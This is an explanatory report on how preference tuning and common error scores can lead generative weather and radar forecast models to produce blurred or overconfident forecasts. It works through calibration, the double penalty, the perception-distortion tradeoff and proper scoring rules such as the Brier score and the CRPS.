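# When preference tuning rewards plausible-looking rather than accurate scientific predictions

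## What does a generative forecast model predict, and what does preference tuning change?

A generative forecast model is a neural network that generates possible futures, much as an image generator generates pictures. Running it several times on the same input produces different forecasts. Preference tuning is further training that makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that people, a network that imitates people's choices, or a computed score ranked higher. Developers of chatbots and image generators adopted it first. Xu, Gong and colleagues (2025) extended it to rain radar forecasts in *SynCast*.

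The model takes one hour of radar maps, spaced about ten minutes apart, and generates maps for the following three hours. In the American data, each map covers a square 384 km on a side with 128 by 128 pixels, so each pixel is 3 km across. If the last hour shows a line of storms moving east with a gap in the middle, one run of the model might close the gap and carry the line over a town by the second hour. In another run, the northern half of the line might die out, and in a third, a new storm might form ahead of it. All three forecasts look like real radar maps, but at most one will be close to what happens, and nobody can know which when the forecast is issued.

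The reason is partly physical. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, traced it to instability, in which two nearly identical states of the atmosphere, obeying the same laws, eventually become widely different. If observations cannot show which starting state is the true one, there is no basis for choosing among the later states either. Smaller motions become unpredictable sooner. In a simplified flow that Lorenz analysed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), motions the size of a cumulus cloud stayed predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. By those figures, a three-hour radar forecast extends well beyond the time for which individual shower clouds can be predicted.

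Better observations would improve forecasts, perhaps by a lot. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) describes using optimisation to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts for past dates to reduce their error, which kept the forecasts skilful for at least 33 days. But that adjustment requires knowing how the weather turned out, while a working forecaster has only the observations. Some of the gain also seems to have come from correcting the forecast model's own biases.

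So the best available forecast of what the radar will show at five o'clock is a predictive distribution, which covers every outcome that is possible given what forecasters know now, with its probability. Nobody can write out this distribution for whole maps, so forecasters work with a sample from it, called an ensemble, in which each forecast is a member. Weather services build ensembles by repeatedly running a physics model from slightly different starting conditions. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has done so since 1992 and, according to its *Fact sheet*, makes 51 forecasts, one from the best available data and 50 with small perturbations. A generative model can get its members by drawing different random numbers. Forecasters then calculate the probability of an outcome by counting the members that predict it. In an example from the Met Office's *Understanding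 ensemble forecasting*, six of 24 members predict more than 5 mm of rain at a place, so the chance of that much rain there is 25%.

### Four properties of a forecast

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 occasions, the forecasts are calibrated at that level if it rains on about 30 of them, but not if it rains on 50. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events that follow. A single forecast and its outcome therefore give very little evidence about calibration, because a 30% chance of rain is not a mistake whether it rains or stays dry.

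Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distribution is, and it depends only on the forecasts. An ensemble whose members put tomorrow's rain between 2 and 4 mm is sharper than one whose members range from 0 to 20 mm, even if 30 mm falls. People also call a crisp picture sharp, so this report uses "detail" for fine structure within a single map. An ensemble of very detailed maps is not sharp if the maps differ widely from one another.

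Skill is accuracy relative to a reference forecast. *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, lists the usual references: random chance, persistence (the assumption that nothing changes) and climatology (the long-term record). In a town where it rains one day in a hundred, a forecaster who always says "dry" is right 99 days in a hundred but has no skill, because the climate record alone gives the same forecast.

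Realism is how closely a single output resembles real observations in structure, intensity and detail. A storm line with small intense cores, ragged gaps and a trail of lighter rain is realistic, while the same amount of rain spread evenly over the area is not.

A forecast can easily have one of these properties without the others. A radar image picked at random from the archive and issued as this evening's forecast would be perfectly realistic, because it is an observation, but it would have no skill, because it is unrelated to this evening's weather. Lorenz used a similar example to mark the point where forecast errors stop growing, when they are no larger than those from "randomly selecting a realistic atmospheric state as a prediction".

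A thousand archive images from the same time of year, issued as an ensemble, form a calibrated forecast. If 12% of the images show rain over the town, it will rain there on about 12% of such evenings, as long as the climate holds steady. But the ensemble is the same every evening, so it can't show how one evening's weather will differ from another's. Gneiting and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which each day's weather had a part that a good forecaster could know and an unpredictable part of equal size. One simulated forecaster used the knowable part. Another ignored it and issued the same broad distribution 10,000 times. Both passed a standard check of calibration, which is why Gneiting and colleagues recommend seeking the sharpest distribution that calibration allows.

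Real models can also produce something like the archive image. In *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar*, Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) trained a generator against two other networks, one that learned to tell generated maps from real ones and one that did the same for sequences of maps. When trained only against these networks, which both rewarded realism, the generator made forecasts about as accurate as reusing the latest radar map unchanged. Accuracy improved when the team added a penalty on the distance between the average of several generated forecasts and the observed rain. They improved calibration separately, after training, by doubling the spread of the random input and randomly rescaling the radar data fed to the model. *Learning to Refine* (2026) describes a milder version of the problem in more recent generators, which produce plausible-looking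 storm cells in the wrong places.

### Learning to imitate

Developers of the newer models usually begin by training a generator to imitate the record. For a diffusion model, the type that Xu and colleagues use, they add random noise to real radar maps from the archive in small steps until nothing recognisable is left. The network learns to estimate the noise in a corrupted map, given the radar data from the preceding hour. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time until a clean map remains. Different starting noise leads to a different map. Xu and colleagues use 1,000 noise levels in training and 20 removal steps in forecasting.

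In *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*, Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026) present FitzRoy, a token-based generative rain model from Apple. It compresses each rain map into tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. They designed the vocabulary so that any sequence of tokens decodes into realistic rain. During training, they hide some of the tokens, and the network learns to fill them in from the visible ones and the state of the atmosphere. To make a forecast, the network starts with all the tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds, drawing at random according to the probabilities it has learned.

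The archive holds only one outcome for each past hour, but it holds many similar hours with different outcomes. A network that cannot tell those hours apart does best in training when its outputs vary as the outcomes did, so imitating the archive should, in principle, push the model towards calibration. However, *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compares four leading machine-learning ensembles with a physics-based one and finds that the machine-learning ensembles struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small-scale differences between members. A model may therefore have the wrong spread before preference tuning begins.

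Sener and colleagues point out that diffusion training does not directly optimise forecast skill. They are right about single maps. A generator that perfectly reproduced the real variety of outcomes would have the best predictive distribution available, but any one map drawn from it would often be wrong, because the actual weather is often a different one of those outcomes.

### Learning from rankings

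Preference tuning starts with the trained generator. Developers run it several times on the same past case, rank the outputs, and adjust the network to make higher-ranked outputs more likely and lower-ranked ones less likely.

Xu and colleagues do preference tuning with pairs of forecast sequences. For each past hour, they draw several three-hour sequences, add the average of those sequences as an extra candidate, and score every frame separately. The best frame at each time step goes into a winning sequence and the worst into a losing one, so a winner may combine frames from several different predicted futures. Training then raises the odds of the winner relative to the loser. This takes only 100 to 300 update steps, after 200,000 for the original training.

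Other groups, including Sener and colleagues, give each output a numerical reward. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the same for WeatherCraft, a global weather model. Roughly, an output becomes more likely if its reward is higher than those of other outputs for the same case. Both Xu's group and Li's also penalise departures from the original model, using a term called a KL penalty. In theory, the result is the original distribution reweighted in favour of high rewards.

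Human judgement is the oldest source of rankings. Ravuri and colleagues had 56 Met Office meteorologists rank anonymous forecasts from three systems, and the generative model came first in about nine cases out of ten. They used the rankings to evaluate the model, not to tune it, but developers can train on the same kind of data. The meteorologists could also see the observed rain, whereas anyone who ranks forecasts before the event has to rely on their own expertise and how the forecasts look.

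Human comparisons are slow to collect, so developers of image generators often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer and can score any number of outputs. ImageReward and PickScore are well-known examples. A reward model that is not given the actual outcome can reward a prediction only for qualities visible in the prediction itself, and an archive image has all of those qualities.

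Weather forecasting offers another option, because a program can compare each past forecast with what the radar later recorded. Xu and colleagues rank frames by the critical success index (hits as a share of hits, misses and false alarms) and by the false alarm ratio (the share of forecast events that did not occur). Sener and colleagues reward forecasts that agree with the observed rain and match its overall frequency at several intensities. Li and colleagues score forecasts of persistent hot and cold spells on land. In a separate experiment, they feed the predicted weather into an ocean model and score the resulting extremes of sea temperature. A random archive image would do badly on any of these tests. The worry that tuning rewards plausibility over accuracy therefore applies mainly to human judgement and to reward models trained on it.

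In tuning, people, reward models and metrics normally score one output at a time, but calibration is a property of the whole set of outputs. Suppose that after a certain pattern in an hour of radar data, storms turn north 70% of the time and south 30% of the time. A calibrated generator draws north-turning maps 70% of the time. If each map earns one point for matching the direction the storm took, the calibrated generator averages 0.58 points per map, and a generator that always draws north averages 0.70. Unless something restrains it, tuning on this score favours the generator that always draws north. Its maps are as realistic as before and more accurate on average, but its ensemble gives a 100% probability to a northward turn that happens 70% of the time.

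Scoring ensemble members together discourages needless agreement between them. Li and colleagues do this in a part of their work separate from the reward tuning, where they train on two members at once. The training penalty rises with each member's distance from the observed weather and falls with the distance between the two members.

Image generators can lose variety when they are tuned on scores for individual outputs. According to *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026), the common tuning methods raise reward but often collapse the outputs onto a narrow set of high-scoring images, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) attributes this partly to the training objective itself. Variety may be recoverable with little loss of reward. In one test, *ReNFT* (2026) increased diversity by 55 to 59% while lowering reward by about 1%. Someone who wants one good picture may hardly notice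 the lost variety, but in a forecast ensemble the variety among members is the stated uncertainty. Tuned weather models are not necessarily overconfident, since the KL penalty may hold them close to the original model, and an ensemble that was too wide to begin with would gain from some narrowing. It is still unsettled whether tuning that improves the typical map makes the ensemble's probabilities better or worse.

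## Why can a blurred forecast score better than a realistic one?

Preference tuning makes a model produce more of whatever scores best, so any bias in the score ends up in the forecasts. Mean squared error (MSE), a traditional score for weather maps, is the squared difference between forecast and observation, averaged over all grid cells. It has a well-known bias toward blurred maps, which usually score better than realistic ones when nobody can tell exactly where the rain will fall.

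### The double penalty

Suppose a storm of intensity 10 is equally likely to hit cell 4 or cell 7 in a row of ten grid cells, and the rest of the row will stay dry. A forecaster who puts the storm in cell 4 makes no error if it arrives there. If it hits cell 7, the forecast is wrong by 10 in both cells, because it predicts rain in cell 4 that never falls and misses the rain in cell 7. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The squared errors add up to 200, an average of 20 across the ten cells.

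A forecast of no rain is wrong by 10 in the cell the storm hits and correct in the other, for an MSE of 50. A forecast of intensity 5 in both cells is wrong by 5 in each, wherever the storm goes, for an MSE of 25.

| Forecast | MSE if the storm hits cell 4 | MSE if it hits cell 7 | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in cell 4 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| No rain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 in cells 4 and 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

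The forecast with the lowest expected MSE shows two weak storms, which cannot happen. The realistic forecast scores no better than a forecast of a dry day. With three equally likely cells it would score worse, with an expected MSE of 13.3 against 10 for the dry forecast. The distance of the miss doesn't affect the score either, so a storm placed one cell off has the same MSE as one placed six cells off.

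The same thing happens with any uncertain quantity. Let Y be the rain in one cell, with mean μ and variance Var(Y) given everything the forecaster knows. For any forecast value f,

expected squared error = Var(Y) + (f − μ)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is zero only when f equals μ, the conditional mean. In the example, μ is 5 and the variance is 25 in each of the two uncertain cells, so the variances total 50, an average of 5 over the ten cells.

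A perfect generative model would instead draw its forecast at random from the true distribution, so the forecast and the outcome would vary independently around the same mean. Their variances add, so for any distribution with a finite variance, the expected squared error is 2 × Var(Y), twice the minimum. In the ten cells, this gives an expected MSE of 10, the same as the dry forecast.

Some developers train on the absolute error instead of its square. That changes the best forecast from the mean to the median, which is not clearly an improvement. If the rain could fall in either of two cells, all three forecasts in the table tie. If it could fall in any of three, each cell is more likely to stay dry than to get rain, so the median is zero everywhere and the dry map scores best.

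### Realism and accuracy

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that this conflict is much more general, so a cleverer measure of error would not solve the problem. They studied image restoration, where an algorithm tries to recover an original image from a damaged copy. Radar forecasting has the same form if we treat the past hour of radar as the damaged copy and the coming hours as the original.

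They assume that the copy does not fully determine the original and that the algorithm receives only the copy. Distortion is the average difference between each output and its own original, using any measure that is zero for a perfect match. Perceptual quality depends on the distance between the distribution of all the algorithm's outputs and the distribution of all real images. One common measure of that distance determines how often the best possible observer could tell an output from a real image. At a distance of zero, the observer can only guess.

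For each level of distortion D, Blau and Michaeli then consider every algorithm whose average distortion is at most D and find the smallest distance from real images that any of them reaches. They prove that this distance never increases as D increases, because a looser limit leaves more algorithms to choose from. They also prove that the curve of this distance against D is convex for most standard measures of distance. An algorithm already close to the lowest possible distortion must therefore give up a lot of realism to become slightly more accurate. The reverse is true near perfect realism, where a small gain in realism requires a large loss of accuracy.

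The curve alone would allow a measure of error for which the most accurate algorithm is also perfectly realistic, but two further theorems show that this is very unlikely in practice. If a measure has a single best algorithm whose outputs, as a collection, match real images, an arbitrarily small change in the problem can destroy the match. If several algorithms tie for best, at least one of them fails to match. Blau and Michaeli give the example of a noisy signal whose true value is −1, 0 or 1. An algorithm that always picks the most probable value never blurs, but if 0 is rare enough, it never outputs 0. The generator that always turned storms north had the same fault, because its maps as a collection did not match real storms.

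Forecasts are perfectly realistic, in the sense used here, if they have the same distribution as real outcomes. For squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum expected error, since a random draw from the true distribution given the available information is realistic and has exactly twice that error. Often a realistic forecast can do better. Suppose daily temperatures follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a quarter of that variance is predictable. Forecasting the conditional mean gives an expected squared error of 0.75, and a random draw gives 1.5. Doubling the conditional mean every day gives an error of 1.0, and the forecasts have the same distribution as real temperatures over many years. But each forecast is a single number with no indication of how uncertain it is, so outputs can be perfectly realistic in this sense and carry no information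 about uncertainty.

The theorem applies to algorithms that give one output per case. A forecaster who issues an ensemble can provide both realistic maps and a nearly optimal blurred one. If the members are independent draws from the true distribution, each is realistic, and the average of n members has an expected squared error of (1 + 1/n) times the minimum. In the ten-cell example, the expected MSE is 10 for a single member and 5.1 for the average of 50. Scores such as the CRPS can also assess the ensemble as a whole.

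### Measuring blur

Meteorologists usually measure blur with a power spectrum. They write the map as a sum of waves of different lengths and record how much of the variation belongs to each length. On a global map, they label each wave by its wavenumber, roughly the number of wavelengths that fit around the Earth, so wavenumber 100 corresponds to about 400 km. Averaging maps with storms in different places cancels the short waves first, so a blurred forecast's spectrum falls below that of real weather at short wavelengths. The wavelength where the shortfall becomes serious is the forecast's effective resolution, which can be many times coarser than the grid.

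A spectrum doesn't show where the waves are. A random map from the archive has a realistic spectrum, and a developer could repair a blurred map's spectrum by adding noise of the right size. Measuring accuracy requires the coherence, which is the correlation between forecast and real waves at each wavelength.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, use these two quantities to work out how much blur MSE encourages. At each wavelength, MSE is lowest when the ratio of forecast amplitude to real amplitude equals the coherence, which is the correlation between the forecast and real waves. If a model's 400 km waves have a correlation of 0.5 with the real ones, it minimises its error by making them half as tall. Making them full height would add as much error as leaving them out. To minimise MSE, the model should leave out any waves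 it can't predict at all.

Subich and colleagues saw this while training a coarse version of GraphCast, a global weather model from Google DeepMind. The amplitude of its 400 km temperature waves soon settled close to the coherence, then partly recovered as the network learned to predict them. They also note that networks learn to smooth small scales faster than they learn to predict them. Some of the blur in a trained model may therefore come from predictable detail that the network failed to learn, in addition to detail that nobody could have predicted.

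### Scores that allow for small displacements

A flood forecaster may not mind if a predicted storm is one grid cell out of place, as long as the rain falls in the right river basin. *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events* (Roberts and Lean, 2008) introduced the fractions skill score (FSS) to measure accuracy over areas of different sizes.

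The calculation starts with a threshold, say intensity 8. In both the forecast and the observations, every cell above the threshold becomes 1 and every other cell becomes 0. The next step is to calculate, for each cell, the fraction of 1s in a square neighbourhood centred on it. In an example from Roberts and Lean, the forecast is wrong in the central cell, but six of the 25 cells in the square are 1s in each map, so the forecast counts as correct at that scale.

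The third step is to take the MSE between the two sets of fractions, divide it by its largest possible value (the average squared forecast fraction plus the average squared observed fraction), and subtract the result from 1. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast whose rain never shares a neighbourhood with the observed rain scores 0.

Suppose the forecast puts the storm in cell 4 and it hits cell 7. With neighbourhoods of one or three cells, the FSS is 0. It rises to 0.40 with five cells and 0.57 with seven. Roberts and Lean suggest a target of 0.5 + f/2, where f is the share of the area with observed rain above the threshold. Here f is 0.1, so the target is 0.55 and the forecast is useful at a scale of seven cells. When rain covers a small part of a large map, the forecast of a displaced band of rain reaches the target once the neighbourhood is about twice as wide as the displacement.

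The FSS can reverse the ranking of the blurred and the realistic forecast. With a threshold below 5, the blurred map counts as rain in both cells. When errors are pooled over the two possible outcomes, the blurred map scores 0.67 and the realistic forecast 0.50 at a scale of one cell. At seven cells, the realistic forecast is ahead by 0.79 to 0.76. With a threshold above 5, the blurred map contains no storm and scores 0 at every scale. The FSS therefore removes the advantage of blur only under some settings, so users have to choose the threshold and scale carefully.

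Roberts and Lean used the FSS to test whether finer grids were worth having. They ran the Met Office's model with grid spacings of 12, 4 and 1 km on ten days of summer showers and storms in 2003 and 2004. The 1 km version was the most skilful at scales above roughly 10 to 15 km. It reached acceptable skill at 40 to 70 km, a scale 10 to 20 km smaller than the 12 km version needed. *The potential for long-term monitoring of precipitation forecasts against radar data* (Mittermaier and Roberts, 2011) reports that the Met Office was by then calculating the FSS routinely, so that it could compare forecasts of different resolutions without unfairly penalising the finer ones.

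### Blur in AI weather models

The first successful AI weather models were deterministic, giving one forecast for each starting state, and their developers trained them to minimise squared or absolute error. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) examined one of them, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. The model has a grid spacing of about 28 km at the equator, but its forecasts had too little energy at wavelengths shorter than 500 to 700 km. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts stayed close to the real atmosphere's energy spectrum down to about 200 km. The published version of Bonavita's paper, *On Some Limitations of Current Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2024), also covers FourCastNet and GraphCast.

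The missing energy affected forecasts of the weather that people care about. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and for Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, Pangu-Weather predicted 986 hPa five and a half days ahead. ECMWF's model predicted 957 hPa, and the actual pressure was 944 hPa. Over a few days in September 2023, vertical air motions, which produce clouds and rain, were about 40% weaker in Pangu-Weather than in physics-based forecasts on a comparable grid.

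Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather does not simply reproduce the average of ECMWF's ensemble. In the first day, Pangu-Weather had already lost much of its fine detail, while the ensemble average still had nearly all its energy. By day five, the ensemble average was smoother than Pangu-Weather at the scale of large weather systems. *On the effective resolution of AI weather models* (Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) offers what seems a good explanation for the day-five difference. It shows that a perfectly trained deterministic model would follow the mean of the predictive distribution for the time interval used in its training. Pangu-Weather's longest training interval is 24 hours, so even in a five-day forecast it averages over only one day's uncertainty at a time. The early loss of detail may occur because the network smooths what it has not learned to predict.

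It is less clear how much of these models' success comes from blur. Selz and colleagues show that low effective resolution improves mean-square scores, especially at longer lead times, and propose rescaling the spectra before comparing models. But blur can't explain all of the models' success. GraphCast's developers compared it with optimally blurred forecasts, and Subich and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that its skill did not come only from smoothing.

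In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the skill to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. A network can then learn how those motions affect the large scales on average without simulating them, which would introduce rapidly growing errors. They tested the four published Pangu-Weather networks, which share the same training loss but advance the forecast by different intervals. The 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days. Some of that gap could come from applying an imperfect network 24 times as often. However, they found the same pattern in a simplified model of the atmosphere, where networks trained only on the large, slow part of the system had about a seventh of the forecast error of networks trained on the whole system.

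Finer grids have not removed the blur. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) describes an AI model of Swiss weather at 1 km resolution that matches or beats the operational forecasts on most measures. Its developers trained it to minimise MSE, and it still weakens peaks and rapid variations, mostly in rain and mountain wind, which are the least predictable. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that this smoothing is "not necessarily a defect", because it helps models stay stable and skilful at large scales over long forecasts.

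### Putting the detail back

Subich and colleagues changed the training loss so that blurring a forecast no longer improves its score. They split the MSE at each wavelength into two parts. The first is the squared difference in amplitude between forecast and real waves. The second comes from the waves being out of step and equals 2 × forecast amplitude × real amplitude × (1 − coherence). A model can reduce the second part by shrinking its waves. They therefore replaced the product of the two amplitudes with the square of the larger one, so that making the forecast waves smaller than the real ones no longer reduces this part.

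When the real and forecast waves both have amplitude 1 and their coherence is 0.5, halving the forecast amplitude lowers the MSE from 1 to 0.75 but raises the new loss from 1 to 1.25. The model therefore scores best under the new loss when its waves have the right amplitude, even where it cannot predict their position.

Subich and colleagues used this loss to fine-tune GraphCast on data from 2016 to 2021, starting with single six-hour steps and ending with three-day forecasts. This took 26.2 days of graphics processor time, compared with about a year to train a similar model from scratch. They then tested the model on data from 2022. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of its energy at a wavelength of about 1,250 km. They put the new model's effective resolution at 160 km, but they used a different criterion. The new model has no clear point where energy runs out,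 so they chose the wavelength below which long forecasts contain too much energy. Some of the restored detail is therefore probably noise.

The detail was still useful for predicting storm strength. For Hurricane Ian, both versions predicted the position five days ahead to within about 125 km, but the original model's storm was much too weak. Across the tropical cyclones of summer 2022, the original model's storms weakened as the forecasts got longer, while the tuned model's storms stayed about as strong as those in the ECMWF data used to start the forecasts. Both versions predicted the storms' positions equally well.

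To test uncertainty, Subich and colleagues made ensembles from nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart. The tuned model's ensembles had more spread and a better CRPS, and the error of their average hardly changed. This is encouraging for gaining realism without losing calibration, but the spread came from the different starting times. From a single starting state, the model gives one forecast with no indication of uncertainty, like the forecaster who doubles the conditional mean.

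*Perceptually Constrained Precipitation Nowcasting Model* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents PercpCast, a rain radar model built around the theorem. It predicts the next three hours from 65 minutes of radar. One network, trained on MSE, produces blurred frames that approximate the conditional mean. A second learns to move each blurred frame towards the corresponding real one in small steps. Training also penalises LPIPS, a measure of how much two images differ in the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them.

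On American data, PercpCast had the best critical success index of nine models (0.267, against 0.244 for the runner-up) and the best LPIPS (0.268, against 0.285). Its MSE was 0.0092. Earthfarseer had the lowest MSE, 0.0077, but the worst results of the nine on the other two measures. On French data, PercpCast's MSE was 0.0049 and the lowest was 0.0029. Feng and colleagues prove that the MSE should be at most twice the minimum, provided the first network produces the conditional mean. The results are consistent with that limit but don't test it, because nobody knows the true minimum for real storms.

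LPIPS is also a doubtful measure of realism. It compares a forecast with what happened, so in Blau and Michaeli's terms it measures distortion, although they found that measures of this kind conflict less with realism. When Feng and colleagues switched off the training term for the second network, LPIPS improved to 0.233 and MSE to 0.0085, but the critical success index fell to 0.240. They advise against relying on LPIPS alone. The second network starts from the blurred frame instead of random noise, so the same hour of radar always produces the same forecast. Feng and colleagues report no CRPS or spread, so we can't tell from their results whether such a model could express uncertainty well.

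Generative models can produce that variety, but their detail needs checking too. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* reports that leading AI ensembles such as GenCast have a systematic, noise-like error at scales smaller than large weather systems.

### When blur is correct

Whether blur is a fault depends on what the map is for. The map with 5 in both cells is wrong as a picture of the coming storm, since no such storm can occur, but it is exactly right as the average of an ensemble. In Bonavita's comparison, the average of ECMWF's ensemble had clearly lower errors from day three to day ten than either Pangu-Weather or ECMWF's single forecast.

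However, averaging the ensemble members loses information about extremes. Suppose a town in cell 4 floods when the storm's intensity reaches 8. The town has a 50% chance of flooding, and a calibrated ensemble shows this because about half its members put the storm there. The averaged map never reaches 8, so it shows no flood.

Tuning on MSE would lose this information. If developers rewarded the model for a low MSE on each map and added no other constraint, it would learn to produce the map with two weak storms on every run, and the ensemble would give the town a zero chance of flooding.

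## Which scores reward an honest forecast, and which can be gamed?

A useless forecast can do well on percentage correct, as it can on mean squared error. In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. According to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996), 96.6% of the 2,803 forecasts were correct. Finley published the results that year, and two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

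Finley's forecasts contained information. Tornadoes followed 28 of the 100 warnings but only 23 of the 2,703 forecasts of no tornado, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely after a warning. But a warning raises the expected percentage correct only if the chance of a tornado is above 50%. Replacing the 100 warnings with forecasts of no tornado would therefore have lost 28 correct forecasts and gained 72.

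### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He thought that if they stated probabilities instead of yes or no, they could be scored without being tempted to game the score.

Let p be the stated probability of an event, and let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, in the form most people now use, is (p − y)². It is 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a forecaster who was certain and wrong. (Brier also added the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score.) If the forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected score is

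q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. So the forecaster does best by stating the probability they believe.

A score is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always makes their expected score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. It uses the squared error (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Replacing this with the absolute error |p − y| makes the score improper. For example, a forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain has an expected error of 0.42 if they report 30%, but only 0.30 if they report 0%.

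The proof uses the same calculation as the explanation of blur, but here the outcome can only be 0 or 1. The mean of such an outcome is its probability, which is what an honest forecaster should state.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a general method for constructing proper scores. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest forecaster's expected score for an event with probability q is q(1 − q), which forms an arch when plotted against q. If a forecaster always states p, the expected score plotted against q is a straight line that touches the arch at p and lies above it everywhere else. Misstating the probability therefore always worsens the expected score. For example, if the chance of rain is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecast of 10% has 0.25. Any curve that bends downwards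 like this arch produces a proper score and, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score comes from such a curve.

### Calibration and resolution

In 1973 Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, split the Brier score into three parts. The calculation groups together all the occasions on which the forecaster stated the same probability. If p is the stated probability in a group, o is how often the event happened in that group, and ō is how often it happened overall, then

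Brier score = average of (p − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The averages run over all forecasts. Meteorologists call the first part reliability, although it measures miscalibration and should be small. The second is resolution, which is large if the forecaster separates occasions when the event is likely from those when it is unlikely. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the weather.

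Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100 and a forecaster uses only two probabilities:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 15 | 20% |
| 90% | 25 | 15 | 60% |

Reliability is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03. Resolution is also 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.03, and uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The Brier score is therefore 0.03 − 0.03 + 0.21 = 0.21, the same as for someone who says 30% every day. This forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones fairly well, but overconfidence cancels the benefit. Saying 20% and 60% on the same days would lower the score to 0.18 without any new knowledge of the weather.

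For a calibrated forecaster, reliability is zero and resolution equals the variance of the stated probabilities. The score then improves as the probabilities move away from the long-term average, so the sharpest calibrated forecast is best. Gneiting and colleagues likewise recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. The calibration condition matters because the forecaster who says 10% and 90% is sharper but worse than the one who says 20% and 60%.

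### Scores for amounts

Rain, temperature and wind need scores for a whole range of possible values. The logarithmic score is −log f(y), where f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. For a yes-or-no event, it is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is strictly proper, and the expected cost of stating the wrong distribution is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the stated one. (The KL penalty in preference tuning uses the same measure.)

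The logarithmic score heavily penalizes forecasters who give little or no probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who gave the event 30% gets a penalty of 1.2, one who gave it 1% gets 4.6, and one who gave it no chance gets an infinite penalty. A 50-member ensemble will sometimes miss a possible outcome by chance, so its raw frequencies are unsuitable for this score. The score also gives no credit for being close. If 30 mm of rain falls, a forecast concentrated near 29 mm can score as badly as one concentrated near zero.

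The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids both problems. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the amount will be z or less. For an observed amount y,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the integrand is the Brier score for the question "will the amount be z or less?". The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds, so it is proper too. Gneiting and Raftery also give it in a second form, which suits ensembles better:

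CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average over such draws. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the observation. The second is half the average distance between two draws.

For the storm of intensity 10 that is equally likely to hit cell 4 or cell 7, the honest forecast gets a better (lower) average CRPS than either a blurred forecast or a guess at one cell. For cell 4, the honest forecast gives equal chances to 0 and 10. Its draws are on average 5 away from the observation, wherever the storm hits, and 5 away from each other. The CRPS is the first distance minus half the second, or 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A single-value forecast has no spread to subtract, so its CRPS is its absolute error. The blurred forecast of 5 always scores 5, and a forecast of 10 scores 0 or 10 with equal chances, which also averages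 5.

The second term keeps the ensemble from collapsing, and its weight has to be exactly one half. To see why, suppose the storm has a 30% chance of hitting a town, each member puts it there with probability p, and the second term has weight c. The expected score is then lowest when

1 − 2p = 0.4 / (2c),

provided this gives a p of at least zero. With c = ½, the best p is 30%. With c = ¼ it is only 10%, and when c is below one fifth, the best ensemble never shows the storm hitting the town. With c = 1, the best p is 40%, which is too uncertain.

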